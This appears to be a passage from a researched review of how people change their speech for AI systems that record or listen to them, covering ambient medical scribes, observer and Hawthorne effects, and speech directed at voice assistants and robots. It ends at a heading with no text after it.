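# How people change their speech and behaviour for AI systems that record them

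## What an ambient scribe hears and how it writes a note

An ambient scribe is software that records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a note from it without anyone dictating. Its best-known users are doctors, who otherwise type their notes during the visit or catch up on them in the evening. A doctor asks the patient's permission, starts the recording on a phone or computer, holds the consultation, and then corrects and signs the draft. The software works from sound alone, so whatever the doctor and patient see, touch or already know about each other stays out of the draft unless one of them says it. Some doctors and patients have begun to talk differently as a result.

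For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area in autumn 2024 and watched five of them at work. The following knee examination is a composite of remarks by one of the 17, P03. A man comes in with a sore left knee, and a phone on the desk records the visit. He points and tells the doctor that it hurts here. "Oh, right there on your medial left knee," the doctor answers (medial means on the inner side). The man already knows where his knee hurts, and P03 suspects that patients find such replies a little crazy. The doctor then moves the leg and describes each step and finding aloud, where another doctor might only say "huh" and nod. Towards the end, the man mentions that his wife's leg hurts too.

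### From sound to signed note

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review for clinicians, describes the sequence of stages that commercial scribes share, though they differ in detail. Each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so later stages cannot check it against what happened in the room.

An ambient scribe picks up sound through a microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop, which turns it into a varying electrical signal. The device measures the strength of that signal thousands of times a second and stores each measurement as a number. Some products keep these numbers as a recording, and others process them as they arrive. In the knee visit, the audio doesn't capture the pointing finger. It also wouldn't capture a wince, the doctor's glance at a swelling, or the feel of the joint under the doctor's hand.

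Automatic speech recognition then turns the numbers into a written transcript. The software calculates which words most probably fit the sound, using both the signal and statistical patterns from earlier speech data. Fast, overlapping, accented or noisy speech leaves several word sequences plausible, and the software can choose the wrong one. Kuhn cites research on home-health visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients. Even a perfect transcript omits what people communicate without words. It records "it hurts here" but not where, and if the man nods when the doctor asks whether stairs make it worse, it contains the question but no answer.

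Next, the software has to work out who said what. It separates speech from silence and noise, groups the stretches that seem to come from one voice, and gives each voice a role such as clinician or patient. If it gives a remark to the wrong speaker, the meaning can change even when every word is correct. For example, the doctor's question about whether the knee ever locks could be recorded as the patient saying that it does. Even correct labels don't show whom a remark was about. When a man mentions a leg problem and glances at his wife, people in the room know he means her leg. P03 has seen a complaint like this recorded in the husband's note.

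A language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation of a text, now drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about the format the clinician wants. Note Buddy, which Singapore General Hospital built for its own clinics, is one scribe whose design is public. According to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, the tool labels speakers and languages word by word, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o summarizes the transcript, even one that mixes languages, as a consultation note. At this stage the language model also drops small talk and sorts a wandering conversation by problem, which 11 of the 17 Toronto-area doctors counted as a benefit.

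The model has no access to what the doctor thought but didn't say, or to what both people knew too well to mention. In the same study, one doctor discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. The cancer was the background to the whole conversation, but the draft note left it out. Pertinent negatives, the symptoms or signs whose absence matters to the diagnosis, are also easy to lose. A doctor who sees that a knee isn't swollen usually has no reason to say so, and then the model has no basis for recording it.

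A note can read as complete even when the transcript has gaps, because language models produce fluent text whether or not the evidence is complete. Kuhn lists overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns among their typical faults. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a draft that included a neurologist referral the doctor never mentioned. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system that offers a scribe to more than 25,000 clinicians and pharmacists, told the same outlet that it finds such inventions "quite rare".

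Finally, the clinician reviews the draft, which can happen quickly. Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, usually has the draft on her screen before she leaves the examination room, according to Gulf Today's *At some doctors offices AI is listening in exam room* (2025). The clinician who signs the note remains responsible for its content, and must add from memory anything relevant that was not said aloud. Missing findings are harder to notice than wrong ones, and in one simulated test of five products that Kuhn cites, omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors. One of the Toronto-area doctors, P17, described keeping a mental list of things to add and remove, and wondering whether it would last until the end of the day.

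This gives doctors a reason to talk differently. They can say a finding aloud in front of the patient, as Kuhn recommends, or remember it and type it later.

### Dictation, human scribes and voice assistants

Doctors have dictated notes to recording devices for decades. They compose the note aloud, in the words and order of a note, and software or a typist copies it down. An ambient scribe instead records the doctor talking to the patient, then selects, rearranges and rewords what was said. But Huang and colleagues saw doctors also dictate loosely to their scribes once the patient had left, with anything from short commands such as "Please fix gender" to a spoken account of the entire visit.

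An ambient scribe more closely resembles a human scribe, an assistant who writes the notes while the doctor works. Ursin and Salloch (2026) compare the two in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* and find the same basic arrangement: a third party captures the conversation and drafts the note, and the physician edits it. Human scribes are expensive, need training and often leave, and they can struggle with a doctor's preferred terms. But a scribe in the room can see which knee a patient points to, and one listening remotely can ask. Ambient scribes can't clear up a misunderstanding in these ways, and Huang and colleagues conclude that they move the work of managing a third party out of the conversation and into the checking the doctor does alone afterwards.

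Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri also turn speech into text, but they respond immediately, so a person who asks for one song and hears another can try again more clearly. With a scribe, doctors usually can't see what it understood until the draft appears. Some products display a live transcript, and a few of the Toronto-area doctors interrupted the conversation to correct it, though they also found the moving text distracting. Most doctors have to guess in advance what the software will need, and learn from the drafts of earlier visits whether they guessed right.

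### Speaking for more than one listener

People fit what they say to whoever they think is listening, which researchers who study conversation call recipient design. Tietbohl and White (2022), in *Making Conversation Analysis Accessible*, illustrate it with telephone surveys, where interviewers who adjusted their request to a person's first silences and tones of voice recruited more participants than interviewers who kept to the script. They cite a 1974 paper by the sociologist Harvey Sacks and colleagues for the idea. Speakers can do this even when the listener doesn't understand them, as long as they expect their words to reach somewhere. A doctor using a scribe is speaking to the patient and, indirectly, to everyone who may read the note, which by Ursin and Salloch's account can include other clinicians, insurers, managers and the patient. Huang and colleagues use the term dual-purpose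 speech, and the doctor's reply about the knee is an example, with "right there" meant for the patient and "medial left knee" for the record.

Conversation analysis is the method that studies such details most closely. Analysts examine recordings of natural talk, turn by turn, to see what speakers do and how others take it. Sociologists founded the method in the 1960s, and Sacks wrote his dissertation on recorded calls to a suicide-prevention line. The analysts' guiding question is "Why did this person say that, now?" They collect many instances of one practice, examine each in its place in the sequence, look for a pattern, and then ask how the pattern affects the people involved. Very small choices can matter. Tietbohl and White report a study in which doctors asked patients whether they had "some" further concern instead of "any". Patients then raised more concerns, and visits did not become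 significantly longer.

Unlike conversation analysis, most research on scribes does not work from what people actually said. The evaluations that Kuhn tabulates measure time, survey clinicians and patients, or grade notes. Huang and colleagues get closer, but they draw their findings mainly from interviews, and a doctor may well misjudge how often they describe an examination aloud. Conversation analysis, however, cannot examine talk that nobody recorded, so it cannot make the comparison one would most want, between consultations with and without a recorder.

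Three adjustments recur in doctors' accounts. Narrating is saying findings, actions or reasoning aloud so that the recorder can capture them, as P03 does with the knee. Some doctors also change how they say things they would have said anyway. They name the body part instead of saying "here", speak more slowly, or close the visit with an orderly summary. Withholding is leaving out, softening or postponing something because the conversation is being recorded. The clearest examples come from patients, such as one who agreed to the scribe and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Doctors who keep a worrying impression to themselves and type it up afterwards are a borderline case, since many would have kept quiet without a recorder too.

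Many doctors don't make these adjustments. Most of the doctors Huang and colleagues studied tended to talk as they always had and correct the note later. A few worked clinical terms into their conversation with patients, sometimes awkwardly, and some doctors switched between the two approaches within a single visit. The group was small and self-selected, and 12 of the 17 had used a scribe for less than six months, so their habits may not have settled.

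### How many doctors use one

Almost all the adoption figures come from surveys, which count doctors rather than consultations. Ursin and Salloch consider the evidence poor and note that companies ran most of the surveys behind it.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran from 15 January to 2 February, 28% of 1,342 US physicians reported using AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category is wider than ambient scribes. Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, asked US doctors about voice-based tools such as ambient listening and AI scribes, and 29% said they used them in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025. Health technology experts cited by KFF Health News estimate that a third of American providers have access to a scribe, though some of them may not use it.

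British figures are further apart. In an online survey of 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, reported by Blease, Kharko and colleagues in *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 14% were using a scribe, 39% intended to start soon and 46% had no plans to. Respondents were recruited through a professional website for doctors, partly by email, where 21% of recipients completed the survey, and partly by an advert on the site, for which there is no response rate. A 2026 news item from the University of Edinburgh, *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, puts the share of British GPs who have used a scribe at "some 40 per cent" but does not name the survey. That figure would include GPs who have since stopped. Use probably also grew between the two, because NHS England, which runs the health service in England, began promoting the tools in January 2026 and published a registry of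 suppliers, as Hassey and Gooch (2026) recount in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*.

Ursin and Salloch report that in weekly online polls by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, the share of GPs who currently used a scribe rose from 22% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. They also cite a separate survey in which regular use rose from 3% to 8% within four months in 2024, and 11% had installed or tried one. The 2024 poll figure is nearly three times the survey's 8%. Timing and wording may explain part of the gap, and an online poll probably draws more answers from doctors already interested in the subject. The 40% is therefore better evidence of fast growth than of how many Australian GPs used a scribe in 2025.

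## How being recorded changed behaviour before AI

The magnetic tape recorder reached the United States just after the Second World War, and researchers began using it to record ordinary talk. They then had to ask whether recording changed the talk they wanted to study. Their recorders only stored sound and, later, pictures, and the recordings did not later affect the work or health of the people in them.

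### The observer's paradox

The American linguist William Labov gave this worry its best-known name, the observer's paradox. In *Some principles of linguistic methodology* (1972), he argued that linguists should above all study the vernacular, the style people use when they pay least attention to how they speak. He thought it was the most regular style because people practise it most. He assumed that every speaker has several styles, which can be ranked on a single scale by how much attention the speaker pays to speech, from casual chat to ritual formulas.

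Systematic observation makes a situation formal, so people pay more attention to their speech. Labov wrote that the tape recorder has a "variable but persistent effect" toward formality, even without an observer in the room. Linguists therefore "have to observe how people speak when they are not being observed" to get the data they most need.

Labov looked for practical ways to weaken the effect of being recorded. His interviewers asked people whether they had ever thought they were about to die. An eighteen-year-old in New York began with a careful account of his maritime training. When he described how his rope broke at the masthead and he hung on by his fingernails, he started to laugh nervously and breathe hard. His "-ing" endings became "-in'", and his "th" sounds moved towards "t" and "d". Labov also recorded families and groups of friends, who got caught up in their own arguments.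 He thought the recording still affected them, but that the ordinary pressures of family and friendship largely overrode its effect.

His evidence concerns pronunciation and grammar, and he admitted that nobody had yet measured attention to speech directly. Still, his interviews suggest that a recorder matters less to people who are absorbed in what they are saying. A patient describing a frightening chest pain may be as absorbed as the boy at the masthead, but a doctor on the twentieth visit of the day probably isn't.

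### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

An observer effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed or recorded. Outside linguistics it is usually called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago where the National Research Council, an American scientific body, began testing in 1924 whether better lighting made workers more productive. According to textbooks, output rose every time the experimenters changed the light, and kept rising when they restored the original poor lighting. Readers concluded that the workers were responding to the attention rather than the lighting.

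Nobody had formally analysed the lighting data, and most experts believed the data had been destroyed. Levitt and List found the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston for *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009). The records cover three departments, where women assembled relays (switches for telephone exchanges) and wound coils of wire. The experimenters started from 4 foot-candles of artificial light and went as high as 36. In the last phase they blacked out one group's windows and dimmed the lamps, reaching 1.4 foot-candles for a single day. They told the workers about each change.

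Levitt and List call the familiar descriptions of the data "entirely fictional". In the first year, output in all three rooms rose to about 10% above its starting level and fell back when the experiments stopped for the summer, much as the legend would predict. In the second year the experimenters changed the lighting in only one room, but output rose in all three and fell again the next summer, which suggests a seasonal pattern. The supposed instant response to new lighting also has an ordinary explanation. Staff always changed the lamps on a Sunday, when the factory was closed. Output was much higher on the following Monday than on the Saturday before, but the same was true of Mondays when the lighting had not changed.

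Workers produced 3 to 4% more while the lighting experiments were under way, but this difference disappeared in comparisons limited to days from the same room and month. They also responded slightly more to changes in artificial light, which the experimenters controlled, than to changes in daylight, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%. The lighting experiments are therefore weak evidence for the Hawthorne effect.

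### Reviews of later research

Better evidence comes from studies designed to detect such effects. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19, all but one in health research. In some, researchers watched people directly or made them aware that they were being studied. In others, researchers only asked people about their own behaviour. Twelve of the studies produced a statistically significant effect of some kind.

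Fourteen studies had yes-or-no outcomes that the reviewers could combine. The overall odds ratio was 1.17, so the odds of the behaviour were 17% higher among people whom researchers had questioned, watched or told about the study. The odds ratio was 1.06 in the randomised trials alone, which is compatible with no effect, and 1.21 in the eight studies in which people knew that someone was watching or studying them.

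McCambridge and colleagues put little trust in these averages because the studies differed so widely in what they did and found. They concluded that taking part in research can change behaviour, that how much it does seems to depend heavily on the task and the setting, and that the evidence does not support a single Hawthorne effect. They also observed that researchers most often use the term after the fact, to explain a disappointing result. In a follow-up article, *Research participation effects*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) proposed replacing the term with the title phrase.

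Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, combined 15 newer studies of primary care, outpatient clinics and healthy people. Their overall odds ratio was larger, at 1.41, but it came almost entirely from studies with a low level of evidence, where it was 1.79. In the stronger studies it was 1.04 and no longer significant. They also cite a hand-washing study in which health workers changed their behaviour 14 minutes after an observer appeared, and report that in long studies the effect shrank as the research became part of the routine.

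Most of the outcomes in the two reviews were behaviours such as voter turnout, smoking, prescribing and hours of sleep, so the reviews provide little evidence about how observation changes what people say to each other.

### Recorders in the consulting room

*Analysis of threats to research validity introduced by audio recording clinic visits* (Henry, Jerant and colleagues, 2015) examined talk between doctors and patients, using data from a Californian trial that encouraged patients to talk about depression. Recording was optional, and the researchers taped 39% of 867 visits to 135 clinicians. After each visit, patients reported whether they had discussed any of six symptoms, such as poor sleep, low mood or thoughts of suicide. They also reported whether the diagnosis of depression came up, whether they talked about diet or exercise, and whether the clinician recommended treatment. Clinicians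 estimated how long and how difficult the visit had been.

Patients in recorded visits reported discussing more symptoms, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences between recorded and unrecorded patients, none of the six outcomes changed significantly with recording. A second analysis, which weighted each patient by the estimated probability of being recorded, gave the same result.

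Everyone in the trial knew they were taking part in research on communication, so the comparison shows only what a recorder adds to that knowledge. The recorded visits also included only people who had agreed to be taped. About a quarter of the clinicians refused, as did nearly a third of the patients asked, and white patients had about twice the odds of agreeing as other patients. Henry and colleagues also point out that they measured topics, not finer features of the talk such as hesitation when depression came up. A patient who mentioned low mood in one guarded sentence would have counted the same as one who spoke about it for five minutes. The data would also not show whether a doctor had described an examination aloud for the sake of the tape.

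They suspect that a randomised test would need secret recording, which ethics boards might not allow. An older British experiment that they cite came close. Researchers put an unobtrusive video camera in the consulting rooms of four general practitioners for a month, and filmed five randomly chosen surgeries (sessions of appointments) with the doctor's knowledge and five without it. Of 27 measures of how the doctors spent their time, only the time spent exploring the patient's own ideas about the problem differed significantly, and about one such difference would be expected by chance. This is reassuring, but four doctors are too few to rule out a modest effect, and they presumably knew that the camera might be running on any day.

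A human observer seems to have a small effect that wears off. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Direct Observation Research with Physicians and Patients* (Goodwin, Stange and colleagues, 2017), nurses sat in on 4,454 visits to 138 family physicians in Ohio, watching each doctor on two days about four months apart. Visits were about a minute, or 10%, longer on the first day than on the second. Doctors spent roughly 30 seconds more on the patient's history, and slightly more on examining, planning treatment and organizing the visit. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors were more thorough in front of a stranger and then got used to her. But in a random sample of 242 patients, the notes from the observed visit and the visit before it did not differ significantly on any of eight measures, including prescriptions, referrals and the number of problems addressed.

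Of the patients, 74% said that the observing nurse had not changed their speech or behaviour at all, and 55% of the doctors said the same. The nurses noticed an effect on only about 17% of the doctors, which means that many doctors felt an influence that an experienced observer could not see. The patients who reported an effect were more often non-white, less educated or in poorer health, which Goodwin and colleagues connect with mistrust of medical research. An average over all patients can hide a larger effect on the people with the most reason to be careful.

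Surveys of filmed patients and doctors mostly suggest that the camera did not bother them. Campbell, Sullivan and Murray (1995) found that patients whose consultations with general practitioners were videotaped were no less satisfied than patients whose consultations were not. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* summarizes another survey, in which more than 95% of patients said they felt at ease and held nothing back. For *Development of a video-observation method for examining doctors' clinical and interpersonal skills*, researchers filmed nine hospital doctors in Ibadan, Nigeria. Six said they had ignored or forgotten the camera, and one thought it might have improved their performance. But everyone who was filmed had agreed to it, and patients who withhold something on camera may also withhold it on a questionnaire.

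*Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* describes a case from Hofset Larsen and colleagues in which a patient and his wife began to talk quietly when a physician briefly left the room. The wife then looked at the camera and signalled to her husband to hush, and he stopped. Questionnaires could miss a reaction like this, and measuring the visit's length or listing its topics would not have captured it.

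### Speakers who put the recorder to use

Conversation analysts study when people show each other that they are aware of the recorder, and what they achieve by it. In 2003 Susan Speer and Ian Hutchby described people who joked about the tape or assured each other that it didn't matter. They argued that speakers themselves deal with the recorder's influence, and that analysts can study how they do it. Hazel takes up this idea in *The Paradox from Within*, using video recordings from an international university in Denmark.

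In one recording a student, Sara, meets a study counsellor, Adam, who opens with an expectant "yes". Instead of explaining why she came, she looks at the audio recorder, laughs and calls the situation strange. He hopes she can "abstract" herself from it and offers to switch it off. She declines, adding that people just have to get used to it, and then begins the meeting with a more serious face. Talking about the recorder delays the start by a few seconds, and both treat it as something to finish before the real business.

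In another meeting the counsellor, Tod, switches on the equipment and tells a student, Mari, that "now we just pretend they're not here", while she compares the scene to *Mission: Impossible*. Later he calls her a writer by trade, and she answers that she is a bit of a hack. A few turns afterwards she points at the recorder and says that, "for the record", she is not a hack writer. Tod teases her for having to put that in. Hazel reads the remark as a joke for Tod, although Mari addressed it to the recorder. In a third recording, a student, Antony, loudly expresses surprise at a camera in a shared kitchen. He had looked straight at it for a second some minutes earlier, so Hazel concludes that he was performing, partly for the researchers.

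These scenes are evidence against the idea that people forget the recorder. Researchers have often argued that a recorder had little influence because the people on the tape rarely mentioned it. But Mari returned to the recorder in the middle of another subject and Tod understood her at once, so both had apparently kept it in mind. They were not acting the whole time either, or the joke would have made no sense. According to Hazel, people stay aware of the recorder, turn to it when it is useful, and then easily go back to what they were doing.

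Hazel therefore argues that people who know a recorder is running respond to it naturally, as they would to any other feature of the room, and that it does not spoil an otherwise natural conversation. Hazel cites a test proposed by Jonathan Potter, a British researcher on talk, under which data are natural if the conversation would have happened in the same form had the researcher never been born. Mari's aside fails this test, but a consultation with an ambient scribe would pass because the recorder is part of the doctor's ordinary work.

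This is a convincing answer to the worry about spoiled data, but it doesn't tell us how a visit with a recorder differs from one without it. Even if both kinds of talk are natural, the difference may help or harm the patient. Conversation analysis also works best on adjustments that people display. If the wife had kept silent without looking at the camera, nobody could have told from the film that she was withholding something. Hazel's few examples also come from a university, where people know what research recordings are for, and Hazel expects people to behave differently in other settings.

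The closest precedent for talking to an AI scribe comes from police interviews. Hazel cites a 2009 paper in which the conversation analyst Elizabeth Stokoe examined what follows the phrase "for the benefit of the tape". Police interviews are recorded in sound only, so speakers use the phrase when describing something that everyone present can see but a later listener cannot. They are narrating, as a doctor does when describing a knee aloud. The recording will be used afterwards, and a gap in it could matter to a case.

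### Why a scribe may differ from a camera

People have little reason to keep adjusting their behaviour for a research camera, because nobody shows the doctor after each visit what the camera missed. Any initial discomfort at being recorded can also fade, which psychologists call habituation, and this seems to have happened between the two days of the Ohio study.

Berkhout and colleagues cite a 1974 reinterpretation of the Hawthorne studies by the psychologist Parsons, who thought the experimenters had overlooked how the consequences of the workers' performance affected their behaviour. The same reasoning suggests that doctors will learn from their draft notes how to talk to an ambient scribe. After each visit, the draft shows the doctor which findings they didn't say aloud, and saying them next time saves typing them in.

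Unease about the recorder should be greatest in the first visits and decline with habituation. Learning should lead doctors to describe more of each examination aloud as they see more drafts, until they know what the software needs. Both can happen to the same doctor, who may stop noticing the phone on the desk while narrating more. Patients have less to learn from, because they usually see at most the signed note, and only later. If they hold back, the reason is more likely to be worry about who will hear or read what they say.

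This is a hypothesis, and some evidence goes against it. Most of the Toronto-area doctors had not changed how they talked, perhaps because typing a line is easier than describing an examination in front of a puzzled patient. Doctors may also narrate less if newer scribes need less help, which would look like habituation but have a different cause.

Researchers could test the idea by taping the same doctors before they get a scribe and at intervals over the following year, with start dates assigned at random. They would count the examination findings each doctor says aloud, since lists of topics are too coarse. One group would run the scribe without seeing its drafts and would write their own notes. If narrating increases only among the doctors who see drafts, they are learning from the drafts. If it is equally common in both groups at first and then declines, awareness of the recorder is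 the better explanation. The taping might also affect how doctors speak, but every group would be taped.

A finer test would track individual omissions, such as whether a doctor whose draft note left out a normal heart sound says "heart sounds normal" at the next similar visit. Researchers could also record some visits with the scribe switched off. Doctors who still describe their examinations aloud at those visits have acquired a habit, which patients will hear even when the scribe is off.

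## How people alter their speech for machines that listen

Most people who meet an ambient scribe have already talked to a machine, such as a phone menu, Siri or a smart speaker, and have learned that some ways of talking work better than others. Doctors and patients may therefore change how they speak at the first visit, before they have seen a draft note. Researchers have studied speech to machines for more than thirty years, but mostly with devices that answer, and much of the evidence predates today's assistants.

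### A slower and clearer voice

Adults often speak louder and more slowly to machines than to people. By the early 2020s researchers had found this in English, German and Swedish, with voice assistants, a robot and a computer avatar. Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, ran a more tightly controlled test with 68 adults, mostly students in California, and 49 children aged 7 to 12. Over a video call, each person read short sentences such as "The word is pig" to a human experimenter and to Alexa on an Amazon Echo speaker. The experimenter and Alexa followed the same script, naming the word they had heard and asking the person to say the sentence again. For 4 of the 24 sentences, the script expressed uncertainty about the word, for example whether it was "pick" or "pig".

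People's sentences lasted roughly a tenth longer when they spoke to the Echo. Their pitch also rose, but by well under half a semitone (the step between neighbouring piano keys). After a misunderstanding, they repeated the sentence more slowly and at a higher pitch for both listeners, and the children raised their pitch most for the Echo. People relaxed when the listener got the word right, though less so with the Echo.

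The Echo played a prepared script with timed pauses instead of processing speech. This kept real recognition errors out of the experiment, and the Echo made exactly as many mistakes as the human. The difference must therefore come largely from what people expected of a machine. About half of the participants said Alexa seemed at least a little like a real person, but they slowed down for it as much as the others did. Cohn and colleagues conclude that people have a learned routine for talking to technology. The children's bigger reaction to errors fits this, because speech recognition has failed children more often than adults. In an earlier test the researchers cite, a voice assistant correctly answered only half the questions asked by children aged 5 to 10.

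The video-call software evened out the volume, so the experiment could not test loudness. It also did not measure vowels, which are the usual sign of over-clear speech, or hyperarticulation. People who hyperarticulate push their vowels further apart to make them easier to distinguish. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews evidence that people do this for listeners they think know the language less well. In a 1997 study, all 30 American, Russian and Swedish mothers did it when they spoke to their babies. Adults also do it for foreigners but not for pets, although they raise their pitch for both pets and babies. Machines are a good test of the idea because people can assume that a device is bad at language before it makes a mistake.

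People also report speaking more clearly to machines. In *What should I say?* (Adkins, 2024), 68 of 89 people agreed that they change their phrasing to help an AI understand them, and 6 disagreed. Those who said they talked differently to voice assistants most often mentioned enunciation, followed by volume, sentence complexity and pauses. There is less evidence that people use shorter sentences and fewer filler words such as "um" when speaking to machines, because respondents mentioned sentence length and fillers mainly when describing typed chats. The study used a small convenience sample, and people may not know how they sound.

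*Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools* reports an experiment in which Alexa recognized words less accurately when people spoke quickly than when they spoke at a normal speed. Slowing down therefore seems sensible for people who speak quickly, but the experiment did not test whether unusually slow speech improves recognition.

### Guessing what the machine can understand

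A partner model is a speaker's idea of what the other party knows and can understand. Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021) write in *What Do We See in Them?* that it begins as a stereotype, prompted by cues such as accent or apparent age, and becomes more specific with experience. A human-sounding voice raises people's expectations of a machine, but they soon run into its limits, often with some frustration, and lower those expectations.

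To find out what such a model contains, Doyle and colleagues had 21 people ask Siri, Alexa and a researcher nine questions. The participants then described how the three differed, using pairs of opposite words such as "spontaneous" and "pre-programmed". The researchers added pairs from existing questionnaires, cut the list to 51, and asked 356 users of speech interfaces to rate their own experience on them. The ratings fell into three groups: how competent and dependable the machine is, how human it seems, and how flexible it is. A user can therefore consider a machine reliable and still expect it to cope badly with an unusual sentence.

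Doyle and colleagues summarize earlier experiments that compared people who believed they were talking to a computer with people who believed they were talking to a human. Those who believed they were talking to a computer used more concise sentences and fewer pronouns, such as "it", that refer back to something already mentioned, and they copied more of the other party's words. They copied more from a computer they believed to be basic than from an advanced one, presumably because a machine is likely to recognize a word it has just used. In another experiment, people were more likely to use American names for objects when the system had an American accent than when it had an Irish one. *Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach* (2022) reports that people also copy the rhythm and intonation of partners they think are poor at conversation.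 *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) links such findings to recipient design, and cites a description of machines as "at-risk" listeners, with whom a conversation is likely to fail.

Many of these results came from simulated machines. *The State of Speech in HCI* (Clark, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 68 papers on speech interfaces and found that a third of the systems were mock-ups, usually with a hidden person controlling the replies. Such experiments isolate the effect of a belief well because the experimenter can keep everything else the same. But the participants were imagining computers far more limited than those of 2026. If people revise their partner models with experience, they should talk to better machines more like they talk to people.

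Some evidence suggests that people speak differently depending on how well a system works. *Beyond Words* (2026) varied several features of a voice interface at once and compared recordings of users' voices with their ratings. Users' speech changed with the quality of the experience, although nobody had told them to speak differently, and unstable loudness was one of the strongest signs of a bad experience.

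### Rewording a request until it works

Recordings of everyday use show when in a conversation people make these changes. Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024), in *AI in situated action*, reviewed 53 studies of people using AI, most of them based on conversation analysis, and identified miscommunication as one of three main themes. Analysts call fixing a misunderstanding "repair". Between people, repair is usually quick and shared, since a frown or a "what?" is enough to prompt another attempt, but with a device the user does most of it.

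Due and Lüchow (2024), in *VUI-Speak*, filmed blind people using Google Home, a smart speaker, in their daily activities. They call the way people gradually fit their speech to the device "VUI-speak", from "voice user interface". It appears at the third step of a five-step sequence, when the person has spoken, the device has responded, and the person rewords the request to suit an application on the device. For example, someone who first asked whether they would need a coat might now say "weather today". Due and Lüchow found people accommodating the device, although developers want such devices to communicate like people. On this account, command-like talk is more a reaction to how the device responded than a fixed style.

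People need to know what went wrong before they can reword a request well. Horizon CDT's *Getting it done with a voice interface* (2020) summarizes research showing that users get stuck when a device apologizes without explaining why, but can work out where the problem was when it repeats the words it transcribed.

A robot called Pepper shows what it has recognized on a tablet on its chest before it replies aloud. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Public speech recognition transcripts as a configuring parameter in human-agents interactions*, analysed video of 200 encounters with it at a Paris science museum in July 2022. In one, a visitor asks in French what its job is, and the tablet shows the equivalent of "what is your mel". He throws back his head and turns away just after the robot starts to reply. His companion then asks the same question with longer pauses between the words.

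In another encounter, a woman asks the robot to look something up, and she accepts its reply that it does not have this feature. A man with her who has read the tablet tells her that it wrote "clean up" and that she isn't speaking loudly enough. Only then does she repeat the request, stressing the misrecognised word. Without the tablet she would probably have left with the wrong idea of what the robot could do, because its refusal made sense as an answer to her request. A recognition error in a fluent draft note can go unnoticed in the same way.

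The transcript also led people to react to the words on the tablet and often ignore what the robot was saying. It turned answers that might have seemed sensible into obvious mistakes. Rudaz and Licoppe see a dilemma for designers because the screen makes errors easier to repair but the conversation less smooth. The Toronto-area doctors similarly found live transcripts useful but distracting.

### Keeping a remark away from the machine

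Talking assistants also influence what people say to each other. Many reply after a set length of silence, whether the person has asked a question, murmured "uh huh" or spoken to someone else in the room. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, studied how people cope with this in French recordings of 100 encounters with Pepper from 2022 and 11 with ChatGPT's voice mode from 2025. ChatGPT was far better at composing answers, but like Pepper it seems to have relied on pauses to time them.

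People spoke as though any word might trigger the machine. Some held what Rudaz and colleagues call aside sequences, which they hid from the machine by using gestures it could not detect or staying out of its range. In an ordinary aside, such as explaining a rule to a beginner at a card game, the others can hear but politely don't join in. A first-time user of ChatGPT's voice mode began with the habits of normal conversation and gradually gave them up. Rudaz and colleagues also cite studies of older adults who learned to speak only when an assistant was listening.

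The analysis rests on three excerpts, and its first author is one of the people in the second. It shows that people do these things but not how often. It also shows why people still had to adapt to a better language model. They no longer simplified their words for a machine that might not understand them, but they had to manage its timing.

### Patients' replies to an automated caller

Dora, a voice assistant developed by the British company Ufonia, telephones patients for hospital teams, for instance to check on their recovery after cataract surgery. Later versions use a large language model. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compares patients' replies to Dora's opening question in calls with earlier and later versions.

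In the ten early calls quoted, Dora asks how the patient is feeling or doing. In nine of them the patient takes a second or more to reply, and most replies are one to three words long, such as "good" or "I'm okay". Their intonation is flat or falling, which marks the answer as finished. An earlier study by the same group found that patients gave Dora shorter and later replies than they gave clinicians. The researchers took this to mean that patients did not trust Dora to converse normally.

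The later version of Dora had a more natural voice and shorter delays. One patient tells it "not too bad at all", an idiom that a person might avoid with a machine they thought was basic. Others thank Dora for asking, and one asks how it is. Many replies now end on a rising tone, which between people often invites the other to go on. Fuller replies can also give the hospital better information, as when one patient answers "okay" and adds "apart from dry eyes".

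Hazel and colleagues describe this change but do not claim to know its cause. Ufonia changed the voice, the delays, the language model and its instructions together, so nobody can say which mattered. The researchers chose extracts to illustrate patterns and did not count how often each kind of reply occurred. Some of the people on the calls were testers rather than patients, and four of the six researchers work for Ufonia.

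The extracts give two more reasons for caution. Eight of the ten early questions use "feeling", while all three later questions printed use "doing", which sounds more like a greeting and may attract a thank-you whoever asks it. Patients' replies were friendlier in those three later calls but still took 1.2 to 1.7 seconds to begin, about as long as before, so patients may still have been treating Dora as a machine they had to answer carefully. Some may also have had practice with other talking AI systems by then. A fair test would randomly assign patients to versions of Dora that differ in one feature, and Hazel and colleagues suggest such experiments as the next step.

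### Who has to change most

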